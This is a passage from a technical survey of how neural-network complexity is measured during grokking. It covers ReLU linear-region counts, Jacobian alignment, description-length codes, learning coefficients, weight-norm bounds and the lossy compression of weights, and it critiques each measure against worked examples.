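Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, tried to explain the late fall mathematically. Their definition of local complexity is slightly different. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every neuron's bias (the constant b), which shifts the creases about. They then take the average area of crease inside a tiny ball around x, divide it by the ball's volume, and let the ball shrink to a point. Averaging the result over the data gives the local complexity, LC, which they show is approximately

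LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) ].

Here zᵢ(x) is the weighted sum entering neuron i, ∇zᵢ(x) is its rate of change with respect to the input, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the neuron's noisy switching threshold. The sum covers only neurons that can affect the output at x. A neuron contributes a lot if its weighted sum is close to its threshold and changes quickly with the input.

The noise makes this measure depend on the size of the weights as well as the positions of the creases. For a single neuron with one input, weight 1, threshold 0 and σ = 0.1, the density at the crease, x = 0, is 4.0. If the weight shrinks to 0.1, the crease stays at zero but the density drops to 0.4, because the same noise moves the crease ten times as far. The count used by Humayun and colleagues would not change.

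The link to weight decay follows from this dependence. A neuron's rate of change is limited by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices before it. For a network with L layers, Patel and Montúfar use this to bound LC by a constant times ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of all the weights. They then borrow a result from Lyu and colleagues, that late in training with weight decay λ, ‖θ‖ is proportional to (log 1/λ)^(1/L). Raising this to the power L gives

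LC ≤ constant × log(1/λ).

Stronger weight decay therefore lowers the limit on local complexity, but the effect is weak. Reducing λ a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, triples the limit.

Patel and Montúfar call this corollary informal. The result they borrow applies to networks that are smooth everywhere, but a ReLU network has a corner at every crease. They also prove a rigorous bound, but it holds only at the global optimum of a related problem, which is to find the smallest weights that classify every training example with a fixed margin. Training may never reach that optimum. Neither bound uses the positions of the data, so neither bears on migration towards the decision boundary. An upper limit on complexity late in training also doesn't imply that complexity first rises and then falls. Patel and Montúfar leave the course of training as an open problem.

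Their experiments support part of this account. Networks with more weight decay typically ended with lower local complexity, and on 1,000 MNIST images local complexity fell late in training as robustness rose. When the starting weights were twice the usual size, the average slope of the network's output fell too. With ordinary starting weights, the slope sometimes rose while local complexity fell, so fewer boundaries between linear regions near the data did not always mean a flatter function there.

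### Jacobian alignment

*GrokAlign*, a later paper by Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), studies the slopes themselves. The Jacobian J of a network at an input x is the table of its slopes there, with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. The paper calls a network Jacobian-aligned at x if every row of J is a multiple of x, so that J = c xᵀ for some list of numbers c.

The main theorem covers ReLU and similar networks whose affine functions have no constant term at the training points, and it assumes that the sum of the squared entries of each Jacobian is at most some value α. The network with the lowest training loss is then aligned at every training point. This is because the score for a class is the dot product of its Jacobian row with x, and for a row of fixed length this is largest when the row points in the same direction as x. With ten classes and the cross-entropy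 loss, the optimal Jacobian puts 90% of α on the correct class and divides the rest among the nine wrong ones, whose rows point in the opposite direction to x.

A second theorem covers Jacobians of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of a single direction. Within one linear region, a network with such a Jacobian is most robust to small changes to x when the network is aligned.

The theorems don't establish Walker and colleagues' conclusion that alignment causes grokking. They describe the network at its training points and don't cover its accuracy on unseen data. The main theorem would apply just as well to training images with random labels. The evidence for a link with generalisation therefore comes from the experiments.

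Walker and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the Jacobian at the training points, a method called GrokAlign. They used the MNIST setup from *Omnigrok*, in which unusually large starting weights delay generalisation, and repeated each run from ten random starts. With the cross-entropy loss, the penalised networks reached 85% test accuracy in 7.56 times fewer steps on average. With squared error, the factor was only 1.69. Computing the penalty makes each step slower, so the speedups in time were smaller, at a little over 6 times and 1.46 times respectively. When they instead kept the Jacobians large, the network did not generalise.

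This is stronger evidence than a drop in complexity that coincides with generalisation, because Walker and colleagues changed the slopes and the timing of generalisation changed with them. But large starting weights also produce large Jacobians, so the penalty may mainly undo the condition that caused the delay. The penalty also acts on the function's steepness, which can decrease without removing any of the boundaries between linear regions.

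On modular addition, the task behind most of the evidence on compression, the penalty did not speed up grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Walker and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours a classification-style solution over the circular algorithm that this transformer normally learns. When they stopped the network from learning in its usual way, by freezing the tables that translate numbers into and out of its internal representation, the penalised transformer did grok earlier than one with weight decay alone.

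Walker and colleagues use the centroid, the sum of the Jacobian's rows, to connect alignment to region migration. In their pictures of an aligned network, the linear regions flatten around inputs of the same class. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) further argue that centroids line up along shared directions when creases accumulate along common boundaries.

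### Fewer regions, or regions elsewhere

Local complexity and the LMN both show a network's behaviour around its data becoming more complicated during memorisation and simpler late in training. The LMN that Liu and colleagues measured started low, whereas local complexity often falls at first.

Migration can move the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose one output is flat near a first image, rises in a straight line, and is flat again near a second image from another class. The path between the images has two creases and three linear regions, wherever the creases lie. If the creases are 1% of the way in from each end, they are close to the data, and the output is nearly a straight line, so the LMN of the pair is about 1. If they move to 45% and 55% of the way along the path, the output is linear around both images but is now almost a step, and the LMN rises to about 1.4.

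Local complexity can therefore fall without the function becoming simpler overall. The drop around random points suggests that creases didn't only move away from the data. But random points in a 784-dimensional space rarely land near the decision boundary, where the creases were gathering. The SplineCam counts cover only flat slices, so the total number of regions could have fallen, stayed the same or risen. The falling LMN on modular addition is harder to explain by migration alone, since most of the paths it uses run between inputs with different answers and so must cross a decision boundary. But Liu and colleagues measured small SiLU networks and Humayun and colleagues measured a transformer, and neither group tracked both quantities in the same network.

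## From a number of linear maps to a description length

The LMN and local complexity are plain numbers, whereas description lengths are measured in bits. Liu and colleagues link the two by treating a network as a set of separate linear maps, each handling some of the inputs. The compressed information is then "basically LMN times the size of one linear mapping". They propose the LMN as a neural-network version of Kolmogorov complexity. If this is right, the LMN times the size of one map is the model's description length L(H) in a two-part code, and a falling LMN is literally compression.

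### The cost of sending the maps

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a network in this form. She has to send the numbers that make up each map, to some agreed precision. She also has to tell Bob which map to use for which input. With c maps of s numbers each, b bits per number, and N inputs in equal groups, the message takes

c · s · b + N log₂ c bits.

The XOR network is a good test because Liu and colleagues report its LMN as 15 at one turning point and 20 at the next. They measured it from the first hidden layer, which has 100 neurons, to the 32 outputs. One affine map between the two has 100 × 32 weights and 32 constants, or 3,232 numbers, so 15 maps need 48,480. The part of the network that these maps replace has only 13,332 numbers, with 10,100 leading into the second hidden layer and 3,232 leading out of it. Alice has to send the earlier layers in either case.

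| What Alice sends | Numbers | Bits, at 32 per number | Bits, at 1 per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 maps and a list of which input uses which | 48,480 | 1,555,000 | 52,500 |
| 20 maps and a list | 64,640 | 2,073,000 | 69,100 |
| The two layers of weights | 13,332 | 427,000 | 13,300 |
| The answers to all 1,024 inputs | none | 5,120 | 5,120 |

The 15 maps take 3.6 times as many numbers as the weights they replace, and would save space only if there were four or fewer. Even at one bit per number, enough to store only its sign, they take ten times as many bits as a lookup table of every answer.

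The list that assigns inputs to maps takes about 4,000 bits for 15 maps, which is most of the lookup table's length, and it covers only the inputs on it. To assign any other input to a map, Bob needs a rule. In a ReLU network, the map depends on which neurons are on, and Bob needs the 10,100 numbers of the second hidden layer to work out which ones are. Once he has those numbers and the output weights, he can calculate every map himself, so Alice has no reason to send any.

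When the inputs form separate groups, the normalised eigenvalues are the shares of inputs in each group, so their entropy, log₂ LMN, is the average number of bits Alice needs to name each input's map in the list. However, the LMN doesn't reliably measure the number of maps. If two groups contain 90% and 10% of the inputs, the LMN is 1.38, but Alice has to send two whole maps.

For the XOR network, then, the LMN is an index of complexity, not the length of a short description. It can still be useful for comparing the same network at different times. But equal falls in the LMN need not shorten the description by the same number of bits, because the reduction depends on how much the maps have in common.

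### Maps with shared parts

The maps take many bits to describe because Alice encodes each one separately, while the network computes all of them from the same weights. In a ReLU version of the XOR network, every map has the form W₃DW₂, where W₂ and W₃ are the two weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Only D changes from one map to another. The constants in each map come from the same weights in the same way.

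Depth makes the saving much larger. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used a tent function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Three ReLU neurons can compute it:

f(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)).

The output also lies between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy of f. As x goes from 0 to ½, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, and the second copy draws a complete tent. It draws another as x goes from ½ to 1 and f(x) falls back to 0. Two copies therefore give two peaks and four linear pieces, and L copies give 2^L pieces. Each copy needs five non-zero numbers, so ten copies have 50 numbers and 1,024 pieces, and twenty have 100 numbers and over a million pieces. *From Approximation to Emergence* also contrasts linear growth in parameters with exponential growth in pieces.

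Since the copies are identical, Alice can send f once and then the number of copies, which takes only about log₂ L bits. But most straight paths between two inputs would cross many peaks, so most connectivities would be close to zero, and the function's LMN would be a large fraction of the number of inputs.

Telgarsky also proved that a shallow network needs far more nodes to approximate these functions closely. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes that no network with at most k layers and at most 2^k nodes can approximate closely. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 nodes, and a network of 20 layers would need more than a million.

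In *CantorNet*, Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser (2024) built two networks with the same jagged decision boundary. One applies a zigzag function k times, using five neurons with the same weights at each step. The other lists the flat pieces of the boundary, which takes 2^(k+1) − 1 affine functions. At k = 10, this is about 50 neurons against 2,047 affine functions. Any measure based on the boundary alone gives the two networks the same score. Lewandowski and colleagues measure description length by the number of neurons, so they put the complexity of the shortest version at order k. The description is even shorter in bits, since a program needs only the repeated step and the number k.

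Modular addition also has many pieces and a short description. The answer drops back to 0 when a + b reaches 113, so a list of linear pieces doesn't show that one rule covers them all.

### Frequencies as the unit

A better unit for modular addition is the key frequency. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, a 113 × 512 matrix W turns the activity of 512 neurons into scores for the 113 possible answers. It has 57,856 entries but is approximately of rank 10, because

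W ≈ Σₖ [cos(wₖ) uₖᵀ + sin(wₖ) vₖᵀ], for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Here wₖ is 2πk/113, and cos(wₖ) is the column of 113 values cos(wₖc), one for each answer c. The 512 entries in each of the columns uₖ and vₖ set how strongly each neuron contributes to the cosine and to the sine. The approximation differs from W by less than 0.55% of W's overall size.

Alice therefore has to name each key frequency and give its two directions. There are 56 frequencies to choose from, so naming five takes 22 bits. The ten directions contain 5,120 numbers, less than a tenth as many as the original matrix. She can reduce this further because 433 of the neurons mostly follow a single frequency and need two numbers each instead of ten. If the other 79 neurons keep all ten, about 1,660 numbers remain.

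Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network needs nothing beyond these ten directions. When they kept only the part of the neurons' activity along them, the loss halved.

If Bob only wants the network's answers, he doesn't need its weights. Nanda and colleagues fitted all 1.4 million output scores with the formula Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which has five adjustable coefficients. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation, and the fitted scores had a lower test loss than the network's own. At eight bits per coefficient, the frequencies and coefficients take 62 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to state the formula. This description of the function is far shorter than any description of the matrix that computes it.

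The number of frequencies has drawbacks as a general measure of complexity. It depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines two-layer networks trained on every pair in the table. Each neuron settles on one frequency, but all the frequencies appear about equally often across the neurons. Such a network would be as complex as possible by this count, although "use them all" takes fewer bits to state than a choice of five. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares training rules on addition mod 31. A network trained with one of the alternative rules relied on its strongest frequencies, as the ordinary network did, but it relied on more of them.

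The choice of unit is also disputable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* presents the various solutions as one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which neurons respond to approximate cosets (roughly, evenly spaced groups of numbers). Choosing between frequencies and cosets requires first reverse-engineering the network, which nobody has done for most networks.

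In grokking, the frequency count may still fall at the right time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a three-stage process in two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that aren't part of the final solution. Pruning a frequency removes its name and two directions from Alice's message.

### Description length from volume

A code can also work without referring to units. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a network architecture, and Alice wants to tell Bob a setting of the weights that is good enough, meaning that its loss is within ε of the best. If a fraction V of all possible settings is good enough, specifying one takes about log₂(1/V) bits. A solution that tolerates large changes to its weights occupies a large volume, so it takes few bits to specify.

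Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient (unrelated to the weight decay λ above), and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Measured around one particular setting of the weights, λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Some losses with just two weights, each between −1 and 1, show how it behaves:

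| Loss | λ | m | Bits to name a good setting, ε = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 10.3 |
| w₁² | ½ | 1 | 5.0 |
| (w₁w₂)² | ½ | 2 | 2.8 |

In the first row both weights have to be close to zero. In the second, w₂ has no effect, so Alice doesn't have to specify it. In the third, either weight can be close to zero, and Alice can choose whichever is easier to name.

If every weight in a model matters independently, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights. Neural networks are singular, meaning that some changes to their weights don't affect the output, so their λ is below d/2.

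Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this into a version of MDL. They proved that a two-part code exists whose excess length, compared with a code that already knows the true distribution of the data, is

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where n is the number of training examples. Alice sets the tolerance to about 1/n, because n examples can't distinguish between models that are closer together than that. Sending weights more precisely lengthens the first part of the message without shortening the second by as much.

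For the XOR network, the formula gives a shorter description than a lookup table only if λ is small. The network had about 819 training pairs, whose answers take 4,095 bits in a lookup table. If λ = d/2, where d = 13,332 is the count of numbers in the last two layers, the leading term is about 64,500 bits. It would be below 4,095 bits only if λ were below about 420. This comparison is rough, because the formula holds for large n and leaves out a constant.

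The theorem also rests on two assumptions that cannot both hold in noiseless modular addition. Urdshals and colleagues require every model to give every outcome at least some minimum probability above zero, and one of the models to match the true distribution exactly. Wrong answers have a true probability of zero, so a model that matches the distribution cannot give them the minimum probability.

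### The learning coefficient of modular addition

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a write-up of a hackathon project, reports estimates that fit the theory fairly well. The estimated coefficient grew in proportion to p in networks that had learned addition mod p, and roughly in proportion to p² in networks of the same design that had memorised a random operation. For the memorising networks, the estimate almost equalled the number of memorised answers, apart from a constant offset, up to p = 25, but the fit was worse for larger p.

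The coefficient hardly depended on the number of frequencies. For the largest prime, different runs learned between four and seven, but their coefficients were within about 10% of each other. The post compares each frequency's circuit to a separate way of solving the task, as with the loss (w₁w₂)², where adding a second way raises m but leaves λ at ½. A code based on volume can therefore describe a network with seven frequencies as briefly as one with four, although a list of its directions would be nearly twice as long. This explanation is incomplete, because the measured coefficients were about double the prediction for a single circuit, and networks with several circuits reached a lower loss than it implies.

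Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived exact formulas for two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. For modular addition, each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. One combination has no effect, because larger incoming weights can cancel smaller outgoing ones. K neurons in general position therefore give

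λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

as long as K is not too large. For p = 31, each neuron adds 46 to λ. If a network of 100 neurons uses only ten distinct ones, and those ten are in general position, the coefficient drops from 4,600 to 460.

In Cullen and colleagues' analysis, the memorising solution has a higher coefficient than the generalising one. This difference, multiplied by log n, determines which solution a Bayesian learner with n examples favours. They do not treat n as training time. The dataset stays the same during grokking, so the coefficient can show which solution is statistically preferable but not when training will reach it.

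Like the other measures in this section, volume codes are biased because they depend on the architecture. A network needs separate weights for each of the p input symbols, so its λ grows with p even after it has generalised, whereas the program `return (a + b) % p` grows by only a few characters.

### A check on language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection with practical compression on Pythia, a family of language models, using versions with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A solution that occupies a large volume should survive coarser rounding. The theory predicts a requirement of about

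(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

Models with higher estimated LLCs needed finer rounding. Across a wide range of training checkpoints, the relation was nearly linear (R² = 0.98), though the fits left out some checkpoints. Factorising the weight matrices, a different compression method, also worked less well on models with higher LLCs.

The step from the theorem to rounding is informal. The formula comes from matching the volume of a grid cell to the volume of good weight settings, but a cell can have the right volume and still not fit inside the region of good settings. When the loss is w₁² and ε is 1/1,024, the formula gives 2.5 bits per weight, or five in total. But w₁ needs about five bits and w₂ needs none, so a grid with the same spacing for both weights would use about ten. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the LLC estimates are sensitive to the estimator's settings and probably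 differ from the true values.

In these models, the LLC rose as training went on and the models became harder to compress, so falling complexity isn't a general feature of training. This is compatible with the compression account of grokking, because a language model keeps learning new things from a huge dataset, whereas a small network on modular addition has nothing new to learn after it has fitted its training pairs.

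### Programs inside a transformer

A volume code gives shorter descriptions to functions that the architecture represents easily. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) looked for codes without this limitation. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest message for any dataset is at most a constant longer than the shortest message in any other two-part code. This requires a model class that can compute anything computable, and a code that gives every function f at least one description of about K(f) bits, where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f.

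They showed that transformers can approach this ideal as their size increases. Their construction uses fixed weights that make the transformer interpret programs, and stores the program in a row of extra input symbols. Alice then needs one bit for each bit of the program, plus a constant number of bits for the interpreter. The layers have to share their weights, as the copies of the tent function do. Otherwise the description can grow with the number of layers, even when they all do the same thing.

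The interpreter could easily take more bits to describe than the program when the rule is as short as modular addition. Shaw and colleagues say their guarantees aren't enough to ensure good performance in practice.

They also built a version that ordinary training methods can minimise. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, so Alice needs fewer bits for weights that don't have to be precise. The description is also shorter when weights cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

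| Transformer | Model cost in bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Trained to minimise description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Weights set by hand, then the same objective | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The short solution generalises perfectly and scores better on the objective by a factor of about 3,000, but training from random weights didn't reach it. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the clustering, which collapsed to a single cluster where the good solution had several. An objective that favours short descriptions is therefore not enough to make a network grok. Training must also be able to reach the short solution.

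### The weight norm as information

One of Liu and colleagues' arguments for the LMN was that it can be interpreted as information, while the L2 norm of the weights can't. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has since proved a connection between the norm and information for one class of networks. These are looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers over and over, and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ. Among all such networks that compute a function f, the smallest norm satisfies

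min ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to S = ‖θ‖²/δ². The network therefore has at most S non-zero weights. We can describe it by listing their positions, at about log₂ S bits each, and their values. This makes K(f) at most about S log₂ S, so S can't be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

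In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large weight matrix. Each non-zero weight has the smallest possible size, but its position encodes many bits. A small circuit reads the pattern, and the rest of the network runs the program. For large n, a program of n bits needs only about n/log₂ n non-zero weights.

Musat concludes that minimising the norm is a form of compression. With the right strength of penalty, the network that best trades off training loss against norm also gives a two-part message close to the shortest possible. As tasks become more complex, the excess length becomes small relative to the total.

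However, Musat's construction approaches this limit only for very long programs. For an n-bit program, it uses about n/(log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n) non-zero weights. The denominator reaches zero at n = 65,536, so the construction works only for longer programs. At a million bits, it needs about 375,000 non-zero weights, whereas the limiting formula gives 50,000. The rule for addition mod 113 takes only 160 bits, so the construction doesn't cover it. A lookup table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, which is just long enough, but the formula then requires about 330,000 non-zero weights in a matrix with only about 105,000 entries. A construction that needs fewer weights might cover both, but the theorem as it stands has little bearing on networks this small.

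A trained network's norm can also be larger than the smallest norm of any network that computes the same function. In a ReLU network, as in a linear one, scaling one layer up and the next one down can raise the norm without changing the outputs. Weight decay works against this imbalance, but it acts on the network's current weights and doesn't search through other networks that compute the same function. Training also follows the slope of the loss and can stop far from the best solution, as it did on parity. Musat's results cover only the global optimum and don't describe training.

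The networks in grokking experiments also differ from Musat's in that they aren't looped and their weights are ordinary floating-point numbers, which can be tiny without being zero. Musat mentions related results for networks without loops, including one by Jacot that links the smallest weight norm of a residual network to the size of the smallest binary circuit for the same function. These results also concern the smallest norm.

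In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the circular mechanism was forming and then sharply as test loss dropped. This fits the idea that the generalising solution needs less weight than the memorised one, but the sum is not a number of bits. Liu and colleagues were right about the norm of a particular trained network, but Musat's theorem shows that their claim doesn't apply to the minimum norm. A trained network's own norm gives at most a loose upper limit on complexity. For example, with δ = 0.01, a single weight of size 1 adds 10,000 to ‖θ‖²/δ², although Alice could send its value in about eight bits.

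## Measuring complexity by lossy compression of the weights

The norm also fails as a description length because it can grow without the weights becoming harder to describe. A network whose weights all equal 10 has ten times the norm of one whose weights all equal 1, yet both take only a few characters to describe. DeMoss and colleagues use this example to argue for compressing the weights. The combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor is an upper limit on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity.

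Compressing the file directly is of little use. When DeMoss and colleagues tried it with bzip2, a widely used compression program, the size hardly changed during training. It dipped slightly around step 1,000, when the regularised networks generalised, but the curve would look flat on the scale of their other graphs.

Noise in the weights makes ordinary file compression a poor measure of complexity. The single layer of the transformer for modular addition has 196,608 weights in its main matrices, or about 6.3 million bits at 32 bits each. Every weight starts as a random number, and thousands of noisy training steps then adjust it, so most of its digits look random and no ordinary compressor can shorten them. The answers to all the training pairs take only 17,400 bits. If the network stored those bits and later erased them, the file size would change by less than 0.3%.

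Removing the noise first would help, but no general method can do this, because it is undecidable whether a given piece of information is random. DeMoss and colleagues therefore adapted a rule from physics for choosing which details to discard.

### The coffee automaton

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, wanted to measure how complicated a cup of coffee looks while cream mixes into it. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when a layer of cream sits on a layer of coffee, and at the end, when the mixture is uniform, but the irregular patches in between take longer to describe. Entropy doesn't capture this rise and fall, because it keeps rising as the liquids mix. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't either, because it is highest for a random arrangement, which here means the fully mixed cup. So Aaronson and colleagues blurred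 the picture and measured the compressed size of the result, which they called apparent complexity.

Their cup is a square grid of cells, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at every step the program swaps one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves one cell in a random direction at every step. To coarse-grain the grid, Aaronson and colleagues replaced each cell with the average over a small square around it, then sorted the averages into three shades (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream). They estimated complexity as the size of this picture after compression with gzip, another standard program, and entropy as the compressed size of the original grid.

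In both versions the entropy estimate increased, while the complexity estimate rose and then fell. The peak of the complexity estimate grew in proportion to the width of the grid.

But sorting into shades can create complexity where there is none. Suppose the cup fades smoothly from cream to coffee, and the border between two shades lies at 0.33. In the row where the average is about 0.33, tiny fluctuations put some cells at 0.331 and others at 0.329. The row becomes a random sequence of two shades, which the compressor has to record cell by cell. To correct for this, Aaronson and colleagues used seven shades and changed any cell within one shade of its row's most common shade to that shade. This flattened the bump in the non-interacting version but not in the interacting one.

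They also proved that the non-interacting version never becomes complex. Its particles move independently, so the number in any large enough square stays close to its expected value. Once the shades are slightly corrected, a program can calculate all of them from the grid width n and the step number t, so describing them takes about log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant.

The correction was incomplete. Within days Brent Werness, a postdoctoral researcher in probability theory, found a serious error in the experimental part. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Aaronson explained that a 2009 result by Liggett rules out high complexity in the interacting version too. The remaining bump probably came from border cells that the correction had missed. Aaronson still considered the measure sound but thought the coffee cup was a bad example of it. He promised a corrected paper in the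 post, but the public record of *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* lists only the original submission of 27 May 2014.

DeMoss and colleagues nevertheless cite the automaton's rise and fall in complexity as an observation, along with the conjecture that many complex systems behave this way. The automaton gives no reason to expect such a pattern in neural networks. They could still measure complexity as the automaton study did, by discarding detail and then compressing, but the error shows that discarding detail can produce a rise and fall by itself.

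### Distortion measured by the loss

Aaronson and colleagues chose by hand how much to blur. Rate-distortion theory makes the choice explicit, by asking for the shortest message that conveys an object to within a stated error. Claude Shannon's original theory deals with averages over a random source. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, study a version for a single object x:

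r_x(δ) = min { C(y) : d(x, y) ≤ δ }.

Here y is an approximation to x, C(y) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y, and the distortion d(x, y) measures how badly y represents x. If we flip a random 1% of the bits in Grünwald's 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001, an exact description of the result has to specify which bits changed, and this takes about 800 bits. If d is the fraction of bits that differ and δ is 1%, the unflipped sequence is close enough, so r_x drops to the length of the loop that prints it.

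De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, tried this on small images, with a compressor similar to bzip2 in place of Kolmogorov complexity. One image was a black-and-white cross of 64 × 64 pixels, 377 of which they had inverted at random. This noisy image compressed to 3,179 bits. Their best approximation took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in three pixels. It also minimised the total length of a two-part code, so they could have picked it out without seeing the clean cross.

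The choice of d determines what counts as noise. For a network, one could use the distance between the original weights and the simplified ones, but changes of equal size can have very different effects. A change to a weight that the network ignores does no harm at all. DeMoss and colleagues instead define distortion as the change in training loss:

d(θ, θ̂) = | L(θ, D) − L(θ̂, D) |,

where θ is the original set of weights, θ̂ the coarse-grained set and D the training data. They accept θ̂ if this change is smaller than the distortion bound ε. They compare the method to the JPEG image format, which discards fine detail that people can't see. In the version that appeared in the journal *Physica D* in November 2025, DeMoss and colleagues call it "principled lossy compression".

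The definition depends on θ only through the loss. If a network that has memorised its training pairs and one that has learned the rule both have a training loss near zero, the same simplified weights are acceptable for both, so r_θ(ε) is the same. An unlimited search starting from the memorising network would return the simplest network that fits the training data, which might well generalise. The measure can distinguish the two networks only because the actual procedure is limited to truncated and rounded versions of the network being measured.

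### The procedure

The truncation relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix M into a sum of rank-one pieces,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length 1, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the strengths of the pieces. Among all matrices of rank k, the sum of the k strongest pieces has the smallest total squared difference from M. DeMoss and colleagues use this fact in their Algorithm 1 as follows.

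1. Pick a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and a bin width Δ.
2. For each weight matrix, divide the singular values by their total. Starting with the largest, keep just enough of them for their shares to add up to at least τ. Call the number kept k.
3. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, the k pieces take about k(m + n) numbers to store. Use them if this is less than mn, that is, if k < mn/(m + n). Otherwise keep the whole matrix.
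4. Round every stored number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
5. Measure the training loss with the new weights. If it has changed by ε or more, reject this choice of τ and Δ.
6. Otherwise, compress the new weights with bzip2 and record the size of the file.
7. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, and report the smallest file.

A Bayesian optimiser picks each new pair of τ and Δ based on the file sizes found so far. It treats a rejected pair as if it had produced an infinitely large file. All the matrices share the same τ and Δ, though k can differ between them. DeMoss and colleagues note that a separate Δ for each group of weights would compress better, but even with a shared Δ, the files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from bzip2 alone.

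### One matrix

One of the matrices in their transformer connects 128 internal values to 512 neurons, so it has 65,536 entries. At rank k, the low-rank form needs k × (128 + 512) = 640k numbers, so it saves space only if k is below 65,536/640 = 102.4. At rank 13 it needs 8,320 numbers.

Suppose the matrix has 13 singular values of 1, which carry the solution, and 115 of 0.01, which are noise. They add up to 14.15, so the 13 strong ones make up 91.9% of the total. The result depends heavily on τ:

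| Threshold τ | Singular values needed | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 13 | 8,320 |
| 0.95 | 58 | 37,120 |
| 0.99 | 114 | 65,536 (the whole matrix) |

This is why the procedure has to search for τ. At 0.95, more than three quarters of the stored numbers describe noise.

If rounding then leaves 16 possible values for each of the 8,320 numbers, each number takes four bits, for a total of 33,280 bits. The original matrix took 2.1 million bits, 63 times as many. But this one simplified matrix takes nearly twice as many bits as the lookup table of training answers. File sizes like this can show that a network has become simpler without showing that it is a shorter description of its training data.

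Truncation also discards pieces according to their singular values, so it again measures distortion by the distance between weights, which DeMoss and colleagues had rejected. A piece with a small singular value can matter a great deal if the layer's inputs are large in its direction. A truncation that removed it would fail the loss check, but the search would have to raise τ for every matrix to protect that one piece.

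DeMoss and colleagues also tested a simpler version that only rounds the weights. Its compressed files were about twice as large as the full method's. For networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction, it showed no clear rise and fall in complexity, so a crude coarse-graining can miss the pattern.

### Limits of the file size

The file size is an upper limit on the complexity of the simplified weights, and the true value may be far lower. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson points out that the starting state, the rule and the number of steps are enough to specify the state of a deterministic system. Training is such a system if its random numbers come from a generator with a known seed and the computer's arithmetic is reproducible. A training script of 5,000 characters takes 40,000 bits, and naming step 100,000 takes another 17. In a language with the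 usual software libraries built in, the Kolmogorov complexity of the exact weights therefore never rises much above 40,000 bits, whether or not the network has grokked.

But to recover the weights from that description, Bob would have to repeat the whole training run, whereas he can unpack a bzip2 file almost at once. Aaronson proposed limiting the running time of programs to deal with the same problem in the coffee cup. Likewise, the file size seems best understood as the length of a description that a fast and fairly simple decoder can use.

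An upper bound is also better evidence for low complexity than for high complexity. A small file after grokking proves that the simplified network has a short description, but if the file is large during memorisation, the search may have missed a short description. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulation has this limitation, and that a lower bound would be needed to show that a system becomes complex.

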